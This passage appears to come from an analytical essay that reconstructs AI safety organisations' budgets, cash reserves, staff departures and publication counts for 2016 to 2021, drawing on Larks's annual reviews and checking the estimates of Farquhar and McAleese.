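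Farquhar may have overestimated AI safety spending at Oxford. His figures imply that the Future of Humanity Institute and Bostrom's strategy centre together spent about $1.2 million on it in 2016. Larks puts the institute's whole budget at £1.1 million, or $1.38 million, so Farquhar attributed nearly nine-tenths of it to AI. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists four core areas of research, and two of them, biotechnology safety and the broad study of humanity's long-term prospects, are not specifically about AI. If a quarter of the money went to those two, Farquhar's figure for Oxford is about $170,000 too high, which offsets a good part of the spending he missed elsewhere.

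McAleese's back-calculations do worse. His straight-line rule makes any group founded in 2016 two and a half times as large in 2021 as in 2018. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in August 2016, spent 14 per cent less in 2021 than in 2018. It may still have gained researchers, since doctoral students often have their own funding and the pandemic reduced travel spending, but growth by a factor of 2.5 is hard to believe. For MIRI, the rule understates growth. It assumes steady growth from 2000, which gives an increase of 31 per cent between 2016 and 2021, and so misses both the expansion that began around 2018 and the departures that followed.

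### How long the money would have lasted

The next table shows each organisation's cash and pledges at year end divided by its planned spending for the following year. Some 2018 entries are Larks's own rough estimates.

| Months of reserves at year end | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 18 | 17 | 25 | 60 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 24 | 26 | 21 | 75 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 18 | 17 | 6 | – |
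| Ought | 6 | 9 | 27 | – |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 7 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| AI Impacts | 13 | 10 | 11 | – |

At the end of 2019, five of the six organisations could not have lasted a year and a half without new money. This was partly what donors wanted. Larks argued that a year of reserves was plenty, because a charity with more could ignore its donors and the extra money could be paying for research elsewhere. MIRI said reserves of 15 to 18 months were exactly what it wanted.

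The danger was more serious for the Cambridge centre. In 2017 it told Larks that it would have to raise money to continue after its grants ran out in 2019. It raised the money, and by 2021 it was spending more than ever.

Reserves measured in months can also rise while an organisation's cash falls. AI Impacts had just over $400,000 at the end of 2018, $270,000 at the end of 2019 and $190,000 at the end of 2020. Its reserves still rose from 10 months to 11 in 2020, because it planned to cut its spending by a third. Conversely, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's figure of seven months in 2018 assumed that it would spend the $500,000 a year it hoped to. It actually spent $250,000 in 2019, and at that rate the same cash would have lasted 13 months.

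The two largest changes came in 2021. MIRI's cash and pledges rose from $13.4 million to about $30 million because of cryptocurrency gifts that year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI went from $3.9 million to about $11 million, most of it presumably from its new Open Philanthropy award. Despite the new money, MIRI planned to spend $6 million in 2022, a fifth less than in 2021, and the Center planned to spend $1.75 million, still below its peak.

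### Stalled programmes and departures

MIRI used its growing budget to fund research projects that it began in 2017 and kept mostly secret. In December 2020 it announced that the projects had been disappointing and that it was winding them down, and most of its engineers left. MIRI spent about $19 million between 2017 and 2020. Nobody outside MIRI knows how much of that went to the abandoned projects, but they were the main reason it hired engineers. Much of the capacity it had built was gone within months of the peak.

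The Future of Humanity Institute is harder to follow. It reported that it had grown by a third in 2016, counting operations staff as well as researchers. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. That is about $4.5 million a year, more than three times the institute's 2016 budget, so it very probably kept growing for a while. By 2021 it had a hiring freeze, Oxford University had temporarily banned it from raising funds, and its governance researchers had left to form an independent GovAI. Larks did not know the reason for the ban. A list made in 2022 would show an institute of moderate size, but not that it had been larger.

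OpenAI lost most of its safety team in December 2020. The straight-line rule can't capture this loss and instead shows the team growing from about 13 researchers in 2020 to 17 in 2021.

Some smaller groups became less active without announcing it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million to a programme at the University of California, Los Angeles law school that included a group working on AI policy. By late 2019 the group seemed to have published nothing since February, and Larks found no relevant research from it in 2020. Six people founded the Median Group in Berkeley in 2018, and it produced two models of when advanced AI might arrive. Its website also listed no relevant research for 2020, and it did not answer when Larks asked about its finances.

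A group of researchers at the Australian National University had produced what Larks called a surprisingly large number of relevant papers. Tom Everitt, one of the best researchers in the group, had joined DeepMind by the end of 2018, and the next year's review had no section on the university. The Centre for Effective Altruism had absorbed the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group in Oxford, in 2016.

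These losses were small compared with MIRI's budget, but they are the kind that lists compiled later leave out. Everitt moved to a larger safety team, so the field lost a group but kept the researcher. The grant to the Los Angeles programme remains in the spending totals, whatever became of the people it funded.

Most of the departures that Larks names were moves between organisations in the field. Jan Leike was at the Australian National University when he led a 2016 paper written with MIRI. He then worked at DeepMind while keeping an affiliation with the Oxford institute, left DeepMind in June 2020, and was at OpenAI by the end of 2021. Rohin Shah went from the Berkeley centre to DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo went from AI Impacts to the Center on Long-Term Risk, possibly only for a time.

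### The new organisations of 2021

Moves like these affect how much growth the organisations that opened in 2021 represent. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with other former members of OpenAI's safety team. Paul Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. GovAI, which Larks lists as founded in 2021, already had a core team of nine at Oxford in 2020. All three therefore began with people who had been in the field for years.

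By McAleese's figures, the four groups from 2021 that he named in both of his counts had 34 researchers in 2022. Some of these researchers had moved from older organisations, not all of which replaced them quickly. Larks noted that OpenAI seemed to have no successors lined up when the team resigned, although Leike later joined.

Splitting an organisation can still add capacity. Anthropic had investors' money and could hire people OpenAI might not have had jobs for. GovAI had around $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years, and was easier to run once it was independent of the university. But most of that hiring came after 2021. At the end of the trough years, the older organisations had roughly stopped growing, and the new ones were mainly staffed by people already in the field.

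### What the organisations published

Published work offers a second check, because an organisation that gains researchers should eventually publish more. The table counts the works that Larks discussed under each organisation's heading. It excludes papers that an organisation's staff co-wrote but someone else led.

| Works discussed by Larks | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
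| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, including GovAI | 9 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| Total | 23 | 16 | 36 | 33 |

The total rises by over 40 per cent in three years, but it does not track spending or staff numbers. MIRI, for example, published least in the years when its spending grew fastest. It had eight papers in the 2016 review and six in the 2017 review, when it was spending under $2 million a year. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, and Larks wrote that it had published essentially nothing that year.

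The Oxford figures jump in the opposite direction, but the institute cannot have tripled its staff between 2019 and 2020. The count of 23 works for 2020 gives equal weight to works that had taken years, including Ord's book *The Precipice*, and to short guides, forum posts and evidence to a parliamentary committee.

The numbers also depend on how Larks did each review. In 2017 a demanding job left little time for the review, while in 2018 Larks added new groups and read more widely. The reviews cover only a sample of what the Berkeley centre's many academics published, so the centre's row reflects Larks's interests more than the centre's productivity.

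Forum posts make comparisons over time especially unreliable. In 2017 MIRI cited posts on its own website, agentfoundations.org, among its main achievements. Larks regarded them as work in progress and declined to assess them until they became papers. In 2018 the Alignment Forum opened for such work, and Larks began to review posts alongside papers. Of the 13 MIRI works in the table, ten are posts. A count of posts and papers together would therefore rise after 2017 even if the same people did the same research, because the new forum made informal work easier to find and more respectable.

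A researcher can also write a post in much less time than it takes to get a paper through peer review, so when a field moves from papers to posts, its output per person goes up without any hiring.

People outside these organisations also wrote safety papers. Larks found about 95 papers from 2017 that took up problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, far more than the organisations in the table produced in any year. Most of the authors presumably had ordinary academic or company jobs, and someone who wrote one relevant paper was not necessarily a full-time safety researcher. Larks also doubted the value of some of this work, because making today's systems more reliable may bring dangerous ones sooner.

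Publication delays also make it harder to compare years. The Cambridge centre had no published research on its website at the end of 2016, after holding many events and having trouble hiring. It said several pieces were in peer review. By 2018 it was publishing steadily, and Larks thought much of this might be work from earlier years. Its spending hardly changed in the meantime, so the increase in papers reflects publication delays more than an increase in staff.

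Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built a bibliographic database of the field in 2020, and Larks used it to rank organisations by the citations their work had received since 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute led by a wide margin in work on strategy and other non-technical subjects. In technical research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI came second, and Larks lists both MIRI and OpenAI as third. Citation rankings favour older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. MIRI probably owed its position largely to work from before it stopped publishing, so its high rank is weak evidence of its strength in 2020.

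Some money produced little output of either kind. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded $1.1 million over five years to seven doctoral students, its first class of AI fellows. Larks scanned the abstracts of their papers from 2019 and 2020 and judged that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety and only one had co-written a highly relevant paper. Open Philanthropy replied that it had partly meant to build a community, and several of the fellows may have turned to safety later. Until they did, a spending total would include their fellowships even though a careful headcount would leave out most of the fellows.
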